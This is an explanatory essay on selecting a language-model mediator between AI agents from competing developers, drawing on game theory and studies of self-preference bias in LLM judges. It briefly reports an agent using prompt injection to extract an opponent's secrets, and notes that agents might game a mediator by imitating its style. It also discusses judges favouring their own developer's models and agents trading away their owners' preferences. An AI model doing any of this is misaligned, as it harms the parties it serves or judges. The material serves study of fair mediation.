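# Choosing a mediator model for AI agents from competing developers

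## What does a mediator between AI agents do, and why does its maker matter?

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that takes instructions from a person or firm and acts for them by writing to other agents, negotiating terms and making payments. When two agents want different things, they can argue until one gives way, or they can hand the decision to a mediator, a third party that either acts on their behalf or gives a ruling they accept. Another language model is the obvious candidate for this role because it can read a long exchange in seconds and costs little to run.

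A handful of companies build the strongest models and also supply many of the agents. If a buyer's agent runs on Anthropic's Claude and a seller's agent on OpenAI's GPT, a mediator running on either model shares a developer with one of the agents. Such a mediator is a *party model*. An agent and the person or firm it acts for together form a *side*. The side whose developer did not supply the mediator has reason to wonder whether it will be treated fairly. How much reason it has depends on the mediator's powers.

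### Suggesting, moving and ruling

A mediator's weakest power is to suggest a settlement that binds nobody until both sides accept it. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this on pairs of people negotiating the sale of a web domain. After a pair agreed on a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately, in confidence, and then drafted a replacement. The original deal stood unless both accepted the new one. Pairs accepted the replacement 87% of the time. It rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the two had not thought of or had not dared to raise. This is partly because the interviews took place after the price was agreed. A buyer with a launch deadline hides it during price negotiations, because the seller could hold out for more, but loses nothing by revealing it afterwards.

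A veto protects each side from ending up worse off than under the first deal, but it does much less to ensure an even split of the gains. If a new deal creates ten units of extra value and gives nine to one side and one to the other, both are still better off and have reason to sign.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives a precise example of the same problem from game theory. Two firms must each pick a message format for their negotiating agents. The first has a powerful proprietary model and prefers free-form language. The second relies on a more limited open-source model and prefers structured messages. If both use free-form language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use structured messages, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each loses 2. A mediator can toss a fair coin and recommend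 one format to both. Neither firm gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, because it would lose 2. When both follow it, each gets 4 on average.

But if the mediator recommends free-form language every time, the second firm still obeys, because obeying earns it 3 and refusing loses it 2. It earns one unit less on average than it would with the coin. That gap is the mediator's *tilt*, the amount by which its decisions favour one side compared with an even-handed mediator. So a mediator can leave one side worse off even if it has no power to compel anyone.

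The mediator's second power is to act for the agents that delegate to it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses the formal definition from *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009). A mediator consists of a set of messages that each agent may send it and, for every group of agents that might send one, a joint strategy that it will play for that group. In the simplest version, the only message is "I delegate". An agent can always decline and play for itself, but it cannot delegate and then secretly do something else. An agent's *outside option* is whatever it could expect to get without the mediator.

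The strongest power a mediator can have is to issue a binding ruling. It does this when the agents have already acted and disagree about who owes what. The agents have agreed in advance to accept the ruling, perhaps by placing the money with a third party that pays out as the mediator directs. Among people, this is an arbitrator's job, and lawyers use "mediator" only for someone who suggests a settlement. A side can refuse a suggestion, or act for itself if it distrusts a delegate, but it has usually given up both rights when it agrees to a binding ruling.

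### A mediator simple enough for anyone to check

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration of what delegation can do that suggestion cannot. Say two firms' agents have agreed to swap customer data. Each can send full records (cooperate) or a stripped-down file (defect), and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

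An agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two self-interested agents therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. A mediator that recommends cooperation doesn't change this, because an agent that expects the other to comply still gets more by defecting.

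Adding a mediator with a published rule gives each agent a third choice, to delegate, besides cooperating or defecting. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent whose choice labels the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
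| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If an agent expects the other to delegate, its best reply is to delegate too. The mediator then cooperates for both, and the agent gets 2. If the agent acts on its own instead, the mediator receives only one delegation and defects for the other agent, so the agent gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The same holds for the other agent. Delegation by both is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

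The bottom two rows show that, if the mediator follows its rule, delegating never earns less than defecting and earns more when the other agent also delegates. The two agents also cannot both do better by leaving the mediator together, since no cell gives both of them more than 2. The word "strong" in the title of Monderer and Tennenholtz's paper refers to this stability against joint departures, an older concept from game theory that the paper extends to games with a mediator. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008) works through the same rule with different payoffs.

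However, under this rule, an agent that expects the other to defect earns 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it has no incentive to delegate. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium alongside mutual delegation, as Tewolde and colleagues point out for mediators in social dilemmas generally. They also prove that in any game with finitely many players and choices, if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium, a mediator can sustain that outcome by threatening a return to the equilibrium. In their experiments, language models cooperate far more with such a mediator than without one.

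It hardly matters who supplies this mediator, because it consists of only three entries: what to play when both sides delegate, when only the first does, and when only the second does. Both sides can read the entries beforehand and check afterwards that the mediator followed them. If both delegated and the payoffs were 3 and 0, the side with 0 knows immediately that the mediator broke its rule. Someone has to run the program honestly and record who delegated, but the program needs only a dozen lines of ordinary code, and using a language model would only add a way for it to fail.

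### Where judgement comes in

The example works because its moves are labeled "cooperate" and "defect", so nobody can dispute which one an agent chose. Real agreements seldom have such clear labels. Suppose the seller's agent promised a "clean and current" customer list by Friday and delivered one late on Friday night with 4% of the addresses out of date. To decide whether the agent cooperated, a mediator has to read the contract and the messages, form a view of what the two agents meant, and judge whether 4% is too much.

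Better drafting surely helps, but some evidence suggests it isn't enough. Polymarket is a site where people bet on events, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote to settle disagreements about what happened. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined these disputes and found that the clarity of a market's rules was a poor predictor of whether a dispute would arise. Disputes came instead from conflicting reports, late confirmation and evidence that kept changing. The study also found that advanced models with controlled access to public information closely matched the final results of the votes. So models can do this kind of reading, but matching a vote of token holders doesn't show how a model would rule if its maker's own agent were a party to the dispute.

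Once a mediator must judge, its maker can affect the result in several ways, most of which require no bad intent. The developer chose the training data and feedback that shaped which arguments persuade the model, and it can update the model between cases. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may also hold whatever the two sides confided, which is serious when the procedure depends on candour, as it did in the domain-name experiment. A mediator that reads free text can also be manipulated by it, and the mediator's developer presumably knows better than its rivals which tricks work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) that in more than 180,000 negotiations between agents run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, one agent tried to extract its opponent's secrets through prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes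 for an instruction.

This bias is hard to detect from any single ruling because a fair mediator might find for either side in a close case. Suppose a mediator should find for each side half the time but finds for its maker's side 55% of the time. At the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the other side would need roughly 780 comparable cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas the side that got 0 in the prisoner's dilemma needed only one.

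### Where agents meet now

AI agents can already get into cases that call for judgement. They negotiate supplier contracts (PYMNTS, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, 2026), and in June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets them complete transactions among themselves (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). Agents from different developers need common formats to deal with each other. Google's A2A protocol is one, and AI rivals are reportedly working on more together (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026). Systems for handling disputes are also starting to appear. In July 2026, a group of 27 companies launched Internet Court, in which several language models reach a verdict (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026). The Legal Context Protocol keeps a record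 of the terms an agent agreed to (PYMNTS, *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*, 2026).

### The developer's interest and the user's

A user and a developer on the same side of a dispute can want different things. The user wants a good result in this case, while the developer has thousands of other cases to think about, along with its reputation, legal exposure and market share. When both agents in a dispute run on its models, the developer may not care who wins.

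Anthropic has run into the problem in practice. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company has asked law firms how a lawyer presses a client's case while still respecting the other party. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees. 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough did slightly better for their owners, while some of the more cooperative ones knowingly took books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get something. A developer might be proud of that behaviour, but the employee who got the less wanted book might reasonably be unhappy with it. The experiment found that the model behind an agent affected its results more than its instructions did, but all the agents were Claude models, so it cannot show how agents from rival developers would treat each other.

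Mediation can also hurt a developer while raising the users' combined gains. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator which penalises certain designs may disadvantage developers whose technology suits those designs, even when it improves the total outcome for the players. A developer could therefore oppose a mediator even if its own customers would gain.

Critics in an older legal debate argue that digital platforms cannot owe their users a duty of loyalty because it would conflict with the duty a company owes its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko reply that this objection is weaker for a mediator that serves two individuals in one transaction and makes no money from their information. That seems right for a schoolteacher selling a web domain. It is much less reassuring when the mediator's maker competes with the company behind one of the agents, because the maker's shareholders then have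 a stake in which side does better.

### Four ways to supply the mediator

Two rival developers that need a mediator with judgement have four main options:

- They can use a model from an outside supplier, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run and examine it.
- They can rotate, so that each developer's model mediates some of the cases.
- They can put each case to a panel of models from several developers, which usually decides by majority vote.
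- They can settle on one model, whoever made it, after a joint audit, in which both sides or an examiner they both accept inspect it before it starts work.

Few studies have tested any of these with agents from rival developers on opposite sides. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which models grade other models' work, from game theory, and from the history of human arbitration.

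## How strongly does a model favour agents of its own developer?

The closest evidence on whether a mediator would favour its own developer's agents comes from experiments in which one language model, the judge, grades text that other models wrote. Most studies find that judges favour text from their own *model family*, meaning the models a developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Qwen. The bias ranges from none to very large, depending on the judge and the task.

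### Separating bias from quality

A model that prefers its own answers may do so because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time. Much of that preference reflects the quality of its answers, since Opus also came first in 69% of all the rankings.

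The way around this is to keep the text fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) does this with four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One model from each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a different model from each family compared the answers in pairs, so no judge graded its own output. For each prompt, every judge saw all six pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

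An answer scores 1 if the judge picks it, 0 if the judge picks the other one, and 0.5 for a tie. If the judge picks different winners in the two orders, both answers end up with 0.5. Write P(j, c) for the average score, or support, that judge family j gives to the answers of family c. The *same-family lift* of family f is then:

lift(f) = P(f, f) − the average of P(j, f) over the other three judges j

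A more obvious formula looks at a single judge and asks how much more it supports its own family than the others:

naive(f) = P(f, f) − the average of P(f, c) over the other three families c

The two formulas give very different pictures of the same data. All figures below are percentage points, and small mismatches come from rounding.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Same-family lift | Naive score |
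|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 0 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, but the naive score makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst. A Qwen judge's preference for Qwen partly reflects the quality of the answers, while a Yi judge has to favour Yi to rate it level with the rest.

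The naive formula is mistaken because it counts the general strength of a family's answers as favouritism. In each comparison, the judge splits one point between two answers, so every judge's average support is 0.5. Judge j's support for family c is then P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c), where b(c) is the general strength of family c's answers and g(j, c) is the extra support that judge j in particular gives them. The strengths b sum to zero across the families, and g sums to zero across the judges and across the families. Substituting this into the naive formula gives 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]. In the lift formula, every term concerns the same family f, so b(f) cancels and leaves 4/3 × g(f, f). Across the four families, answer strength had a correlation of 0.95 with the naive score and −0.24 with the lift.

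### What the lift means for two rivals

The average lift was 6.7 points, but two rivals choosing a mediator need to know how far each model is from an even-handed judge, which is a slightly smaller number. The lift is larger because the "other judges" in the formula include the opponent's own model, which favours the opponent. On average, judges gave their own family 55.1% support. If all four had been even-handed, the average would have been 50%, because the families' strengths cancel out. The average tilt was therefore about 5 points, and replacing one side's model with the other side's would move the average result by about 10 points.

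That is about the size of the bias in the earlier 55% example, which the other side would need hundreds of cases to detect.

The direction of the effect was more robust than its size. Awuni and colleagues had two annotators compare a sample of the answers without knowing where they came from, and controlling for their verdicts didn't shrink the family effect. The annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items, though, so this check is noisy. Across 72 ways of analysing the data, the average lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Dropping Qwen as a judge cut the average lift to 3.7 points.

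In the same experiment, the judges picked whichever answer came first 78% of the time, and they changed their verdict in 55% of pairs when the order changed. Random error alone can't easily explain so many reversals, because a judge that follows a steady preference with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. For these fairly old and small models, the order in which a mediator read two submissions could matter more than who made the mediator. Running each case in both orders removes most of this distortion with little extra effort, whoever supplies the model.

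### Newer models and checkable answers

Awuni and colleagues tested no closed models, which are the most likely mediators between large developers. Ansari and colleagues included closed models, testing two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen line. Their measure follows the same logic as the lift. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that answer. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Terra 2.22 places higher, compared with 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

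Physicians have not finished their review, so in any one case a judge might be right about its own answer and the other judges wrong. The judges can't all be right, though, because moving one answer up a ranking pushes another down.

A mediator would often be a different model from the same family as the agent in the case. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's verdict on its own answer, so it doesn't isolate the preference for a sibling model. But if models didn't favour their siblings, including sibling answers in the average should have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6 places. It didn't fall, which suggests that models favour others in their family nearly as much as themselves.

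The models also held simulated consultations with patients, which are more like an exchange between agents than single answers are. In these consultations, the self-preference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and it didn't clearly change as the conversations got longer.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clear criteria prevent favouritism, using criteria that a computer can check. In one experiment, judges read code and decided whether it would pass particular tests, and running the code gave the correct answers. For the tests that the code failed, the researchers counted how often a judge wrongly passed it. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own code by its error rate on code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

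GPT-5's ratio was 20 for its own code and 12 for code from its open-weight relative, GPT-oss-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 for its own code and 1.6 for its family's. GPT-5's ratios are less serious than they look because they multiply a small error rate. It was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The greater subtlety of GPT-5's mistakes doesn't fully explain its ratios. When the researchers compared code of similar difficulty, the ratio for its own code stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and fell to zero in the easiest.

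On simpler instructions, such as "no commas", most ratios were barely above 1. A checkable standard therefore helps when checking is easy, but doesn't make a judge even-handed when it takes skill.

Pombal and colleagues also found that the open-weight judges they tested in several formats showed considerably more favouritism when comparing two outputs directly than when checking each one against a list. Deciding between two sides, as a mediator does, is closer to direct comparison. More reasoning didn't reduce the bias in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. At low, medium and high reasoning settings, Sonnet was more accurate than at its default setting but, if anything, more biased.

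### Families with little or no bias

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave extra credit to answers from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges didn't, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The researchers collected more than 5,000 answers from nine models and had trained people score each one. They then fitted a regression that predicts a judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency, and whether the answer came from the judge itself or from its family.

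The extra credit was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.9 and 1, but it was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A bias of this size could easily decide a close case, though it would rarely change the outcome when one side's case is much weaker.

Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern on a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria. Llama judges were less likely to over-credit their own family than to over-credit models from other families, with ratios between 0.7 and 0.8, and the ratios for Claude judges were slightly below 1. Because the benchmark has no objective answers, the researchers treated the majority verdict of five models as correct. The five included a Llama and a Claude, so the results probably understate the favouritism of both families. On code, both families had ratios above 1. Llama seems to favour its own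 models the least of the large families, and it also had the smallest lift in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, but a family's favouritism on one kind of task is a poor guide to its favouritism on another.

Other studies found little or no favouritism. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to judge whether an English sentence kept its meaning after a model translated it into another language and back. The judges favoured models from their own family by 0.025 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and nearly all of that came from Google's judge. For most sentences the judges had a written statement of the meaning that had to be kept, and a single sentence leaves little room for a model's style. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable family preference in judgments of health advice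 in three Indian languages, though it could test only two families.

The most serious challenge comes from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A model tends to both answer and judge poorly on questions it finds hard, so when it picks its own wrong answer, it may just be guessing. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much more often the judge chose its own. When they reran four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

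That is good reason to distrust the larger figures in the older literature. It is less comforting for a side whose rival's model is the mediator. Nobody would choose a tiny model to settle a dispute, and on one set of open-ended questions the remaining bias grew with the size of the Qwen 2.5 judge. It was absent in models of up to 3 billion parameters, then 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

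The other reason is that shared ignorance also biases the mediator's judgements. Suppose a mediator and one of the agents misread the same kind of contract clause. The mediator would miss this error from either agent, but the one that shares its misreading makes the error more often, so more of that agent's errors will go unnoticed. Comparing different judges on the same text doesn't distinguish this effect from favouritism, though the losing side has little reason to care which of the two caused the bias.

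### Why hiding the names may not help

Hiding from the mediator which developer made each agent is unlikely to remove most of the bias, because most of these experiments already hid the names. When Ansari and colleagues also ran 200 of their questions with the names showing, the average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The bias must come mostly from something in the text.

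The leading explanation is that judges favour text that is familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and these probabilities measure how predictable a text is to that model. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, against 25% for other families' answers. Adding this measure to the statistical model that predicts verdicts cut the same-family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because two models with similar training might write alike and also favour the same content in an answer.

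Pombal and colleagues found weaker support for this explanation. Even among the outputs they found most predictable, open-weight judges were 1.48 times as likely to over-credit their own failing code as an unrelated model's. Each judge's answer when asked whether it had written an output predicted the bias better. The ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge correctly identified as its own, and 0.72 for its own code that it didn't identify. Familiarity may help judges identify their own code, so the two explanations are compatible.

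If a mediator recognises an agent by its style, disguising that style might reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that swapping a few words for synonyms reliably reduced self-preference, but that the preference returned when they removed differences in style more completely. They suggest that a judge can recognise its own work at several levels of meaning. Paraphrasing would not remove a model's choice of argument or its sense of what counts as a reasonable request.

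Rewriting can also erase distinctions that matter in a real dispute, where the outcome may depend on whether an agent wrote "will deliver" or "should be able to deliver". Somebody also has to supply the paraphrasing model. Hiding the names is still worth doing, because it is easy and makes it harder for a developer to instruct its mediator to favour its own agents, but it shouldn't reassure the other side very much.

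### From graded texts to disputes

All of these figures come from models grading texts. A mediator instead uses texts as evidence to decide who broke an agreement or how to split a gain. That should reduce the bias in some cases, because a delivery log or payment record carries no model's style, and the user's instructions also shape how an agent writes. The bias seems most likely to carry over when the case rests on messages and arguments that the agents wrote themselves. Even then, an agent could try to imitate the style of the mediator's model family, and nobody knows how much that would help.

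No published experiment appears to have used a model to mediate between an agent from its own developer and a rival's agent. Yang and Nyarko call research that places language models in a neutral role between two parties "a small body of work". Their own model mediated between people, so its developer had no agent on either side.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could have a Claude model, a GPT model and several outsiders rule on the same disputes between, for example, a Claude agent and a GPT agent, then rerun the disputes with the agents' roles reversed so that neither agent always had the stronger case. The lift formula would apply to the rulings unchanged. Until someone does this, a reasonable guess is that a party model tilts about five points towards its own developer's agent in close cases. GPT models may well tilt more, since they showed the largest bias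 in both the medical rankings and the code tests.

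## When would both sides accept a mediator that is not perfectly neutral?

A side can accept a mediator that is not perfectly neutral as long as it ends up at least as well off as it would with no mediator. Settling a dispute without one can lead to large losses, so how much bias a side should tolerate depends on what it would lose by refusing.

### A dispute over 100 credits

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent disagree about who should get 100 credits. If they resolve the dispute without a mediator, they will lose 20 credits to delay, and each side expects to end up with 40. A neutral mediator avoids the delay and gives each side 50 on average.

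Now suppose the only mediator available is a party model made by the seller's developer, with a tilt of t credits towards the seller. The buyer can expect 50 − t, so it accepts as long as

50 − t ≥ 40, or t ≤ 10.

The seller expects 50 + t, so it has no reason to object. When the two outside options are equal, as they are here, each side can tolerate a tilt against it of up to half of what mediation saves.

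The grading experiments suggested a tilt of about five points for a party model in close cases. If the mediator awards all 100 credits to one side, that tilt costs the buyer 5 credits on average. The buyer still expects 45 credits, so it should accept the model. But if delay would cost only 6 credits in total, each side could expect 47 without a mediator, so the buyer should refuse the same model.

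The outside option also includes any other mediator the sides could use. If an even-handed one were available for a fee of 2 credits per side, the buyer could get 48 by using it, so it would tolerate a tilt of only 2 from a biased mediator. A buyer that can't risk losing everything might prefer a certain 40 to a gamble worth 45 on average.

Zartman and Touval (1985) found that the parties to international conflicts accept a mediator because it can produce an attractive outcome, whether or not it is neutral. *Biased Mediation* (2024), a game-theory paper, similarly concludes that when each side knows things the other doesn't, both accept a biased mediator if the bias isn't too large. The mediator gives its favoured side a larger share, and the other side gets a better chance of a peaceful settlement.

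### Paying for a known tilt

If both sides know the tilt is 15, the buyer expects 35 and refuses. The seller expects 65, which is 25 more than it would get without the mediator, so it can afford to pay the buyer to take part. A payment of 5 is just enough for the buyer to accept, and a payment of 15 restores the even split.

The seller can compensate the buyer for a known tilt of any size t. The buyer needs at least t − 10 credits to accept the mediator, and the seller will pay up to t + 10. The difference is always 20 credits, the amount that mediation saves.

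The sides should agree on the payment beforehand and make it regardless of how the mediator rules. It should also reach whoever bears the loss. If the seller's developer compensates the buyer's developer with a discount on computing, the user who is 15 credits worse off may never receive any of it.

A payment also leaves the seller with a bad incentive. A seller that knows close cases usually go its way has less reason to deliver good data.

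### Why suspicion is harder to repair

Suppose instead that nobody has measured the mediator's bias, and each side believes the mediator will shift 15 credits to the other. Each then expects 35 credits and refuses the mediator. If the mediator is in fact neutral, they have lost 20 credits because of a mistaken suspicion.

| Situation | Buyer expects | Seller expects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 40 | 40 | 20 credits lost to delay |
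| Even-handed mediator | 50 | 50 | Both accept |
| Known tilt of 10 towards the seller | 40 | 60 | Both accept, the buyer only just |
| Known tilt of 15 towards the seller | 35 | 65 | The buyer refuses |
| Known tilt of 15, and the seller pays 5 | 40 | 60 | Both accept, the buyer only just |
| Each side suspects a tilt of 15 against itself | 35 | 35 | Both refuse |

A side payment can't fix this, because each side wants to receive at least 5 credits and neither is willing to pay. Say the buyer fears a tilt of a against itself, the seller fears a tilt of b, and the seller pays the buyer p. The buyer then needs 50 − a + p ≥ 40, and the seller needs 50 − b − p ≥ 40. Adding the two conditions removes p and leaves

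a + b ≤ 20.

A known tilt always passes this test because one side's loss is the other's gain, so the expected losses a and b add up to zero. If each side instead suspects that the mediator will make it lose 15, the expected losses add up to 30, and no fixed payment between the sides can compensate both. The two sides can therefore find it easier to agree on one party's own model, if its tilt has been measured, than on an untested outsider.

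Lowering the stakes can help both sides accept a mediator that is not perfectly neutral. Suppose they agree that the winner will get 80 credits and the loser 20, instead of 100 and nothing. A side that thinks it has a 35% chance of winning then expects 0.35 × 80 + 0.65 × 20 = 41 credits instead of 35, so both accept. Human litigants sometimes make such deals, which lawyers call high-low agreements. But a side that plainly broke the contract still collects 20 credits.

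### Can bias make a mediator more believable?

So far the mediator has decided how to split the credits. A mediator that only passes on information has to convince both sides that it is telling the truth, and a bias can help it do that. The political scientist Andrew Kydd made this argument in *Which Side Are You On?* (2002), a working paper he published in revised form in 2003.

In Kydd's model, one side holds most of what is in dispute, and its opponent may or may not be willing to fight for more. In his running example, scaled to 100 credits, the holder has 60 credits and a 40% chance of winning a fight, and fighting would cost it 30 credits. The opponent's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 credits, and only the opponent knows it. The holder can give up some credits to avoid a fight. A mediator has a hint about whether the opponent would fight to change the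 current split, and the hint is right 60% of the time.

Suppose the hint suggests that the opponent is bluffing. Under Kydd's formulas with these numbers, if the mediator reports the hint honestly and the holder believes it, the holder offers a deal in which it keeps 50 credits, and the chance of a fight is 20%. If the mediator lies and warns that the opponent will fight, the holder keeps only about 42 credits, and the chance of a fight drops to about 3%.

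Suppose one side holds the disputed resource, and a mediator can warn it that the other side will fight unless the holder gives way. A mediator that cares only about avoiding a fight will give this warning whatever it knows. The holder can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is true. A mediator that also wants the holder to do well would tell it when it could safely stand firm, which makes the mediator's warnings believable.

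Mild sympathy for the holder isn't enough, though. With these numbers, if a fight hurts the mediator as much as the holder, the mediator must care at least 78% as much about the holder's share as the holder does. Above about 138%, the mediator would hide genuine warnings to stop the holder from giving anything up.

Kydd (2003) illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent word to Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the rulers didn't believe it. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin helped persuade Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms. Kydd argues that this worked because Serbia could believe a warning from a friendly country, though he acknowledges a dispute about how friendly Russia still was.

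A mediation service that earns a fee for every settlement has much the same incentive as Kydd's peace-loving mediator, and a model that its developer trained to close deals might have it too. If such a mediator tells a buyer's agent that the seller is about to walk away, the agent has good reason to doubt the warning. The same warning might be more convincing from a model made by the agent's own developer.

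In Kydd's working paper, a side that is prepared to fight welcomes a mediator that favours its opponent, because nobody else can deliver its threat convincingly. A side that is bluffing would rather refuse, but refusing may give the bluff away. This reasoning holds only if people read a refusal as a sign of weakness. If they read it as strength, a side has a reason to refuse whether or not it is bluffing.

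### Replies to Kydd

Kydd assumes that the mediator already knows something about the opponent. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, ask where that knowledge comes from. In their example, a fight would cost the opponent either 10 or 50 credits out of 100, with equal probability. The other side's best offer is one that only the high-cost opponent accepts, so the two sides fight half the time. If a mediator could tell the other side the opponent's true cost, the fighting would stop. But a high-cost opponent gains 40 credits by convincing the other side that its cost is low, so it lies to the mediator just as it would lie to the other side.

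Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator with no outside source of information can't improve the outcome, whatever its bias, when the uncertainty is about things like the cost of fighting and each side is free to reject a settlement.

An AI mediator may have delivery logs and payment records, but these rarely show how long a side can wait. The developer of the seller's agent might know this about the seller, if the seller's instructions pass through its servers. But using that knowledge would betray the seller's confidence, and the buyer would distrust a warning from the seller's developer. Kydd sees the same difficulty among diplomats, because the people who know a country best often sympathise with it.

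Researchers also disagree because they define "neutral" differently. Kydd's neutral mediator doesn't care how the sides split the credits. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, counts a mediator as impartial if its preferred settlement lies between the two deals under consideration. Such a mediator dislikes a lopsided result in either direction, which gives it a reason to be honest that Kydd's neutral mediator lacks. Rauchhaus concludes from both a model and data on international disputes that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones.

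Kydd found in *The Honest Broker* (2005) that bias does harm when a mediator's job is to vouch for the two sides' trustworthiness. He considers two sides that could both gain by cooperating, but each fears that the other will exploit it. If they meet only once, they can believe a mediator only if it would rather see no deal than see either side exploited. A biased mediator fails this test because it would vouch for its favoured side even if that side planned to cheat. If the mediator expects to deal with the same sides again, its reputation can make up for a limited bias. An AI model that vouches for agents before they swap data is closer to this situation.

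The mediator can instead commit itself in advance. In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, Salamanca (2023) studies a mediator that follows a known plan for turning one side's private information into advice for the other. The plan may favour one side, but the mediator can't depart from it, so neither side has to wonder whether it is lying. In most versions of the model, the direction of the bias doesn't affect the outcome. However, when the sides' interests conflict strongly but the informed side is unlikely to lie, only a mediator biased towards the side receiving the advice is effective, which fits Kydd's result. The informed side would refuse that mediator, because mediation would leave it worse off whatever its private information was.

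Kydd dismissed mediators of this kind as automatons, because a real diplomat who wants peace wouldn't stick to a plan that sometimes lets talks fail. That objection is much weaker for software, because a developer can publish a fixed rule and run it unchanged, as with the dozen-line mediator in the prisoner's dilemma. A large language model is harder to commit to a plan, because its developer can update it and nobody can read its plan from its parameters.

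### What changes when the mediator rules

The acceptance condition and the side-payment calculations apply to a mediator that issues binding rulings, since they depend only on what each side expects to receive. They assume that the sides will obey the ruling, and ensuring that they do is a separate problem.

Kydd's case for bias doesn't apply to a mediator that issues binding rulings, because it depends on the listener believing the mediator's warnings. A binding ruling moves the credits whether or not the loser agrees, so being the loser's friend doesn't make the mediator more effective, and its bias only shifts credits from one side to the other. Fey and Ramsay's negative result doesn't apply either, because it requires that each side can always reject the settlement and take its outside option.

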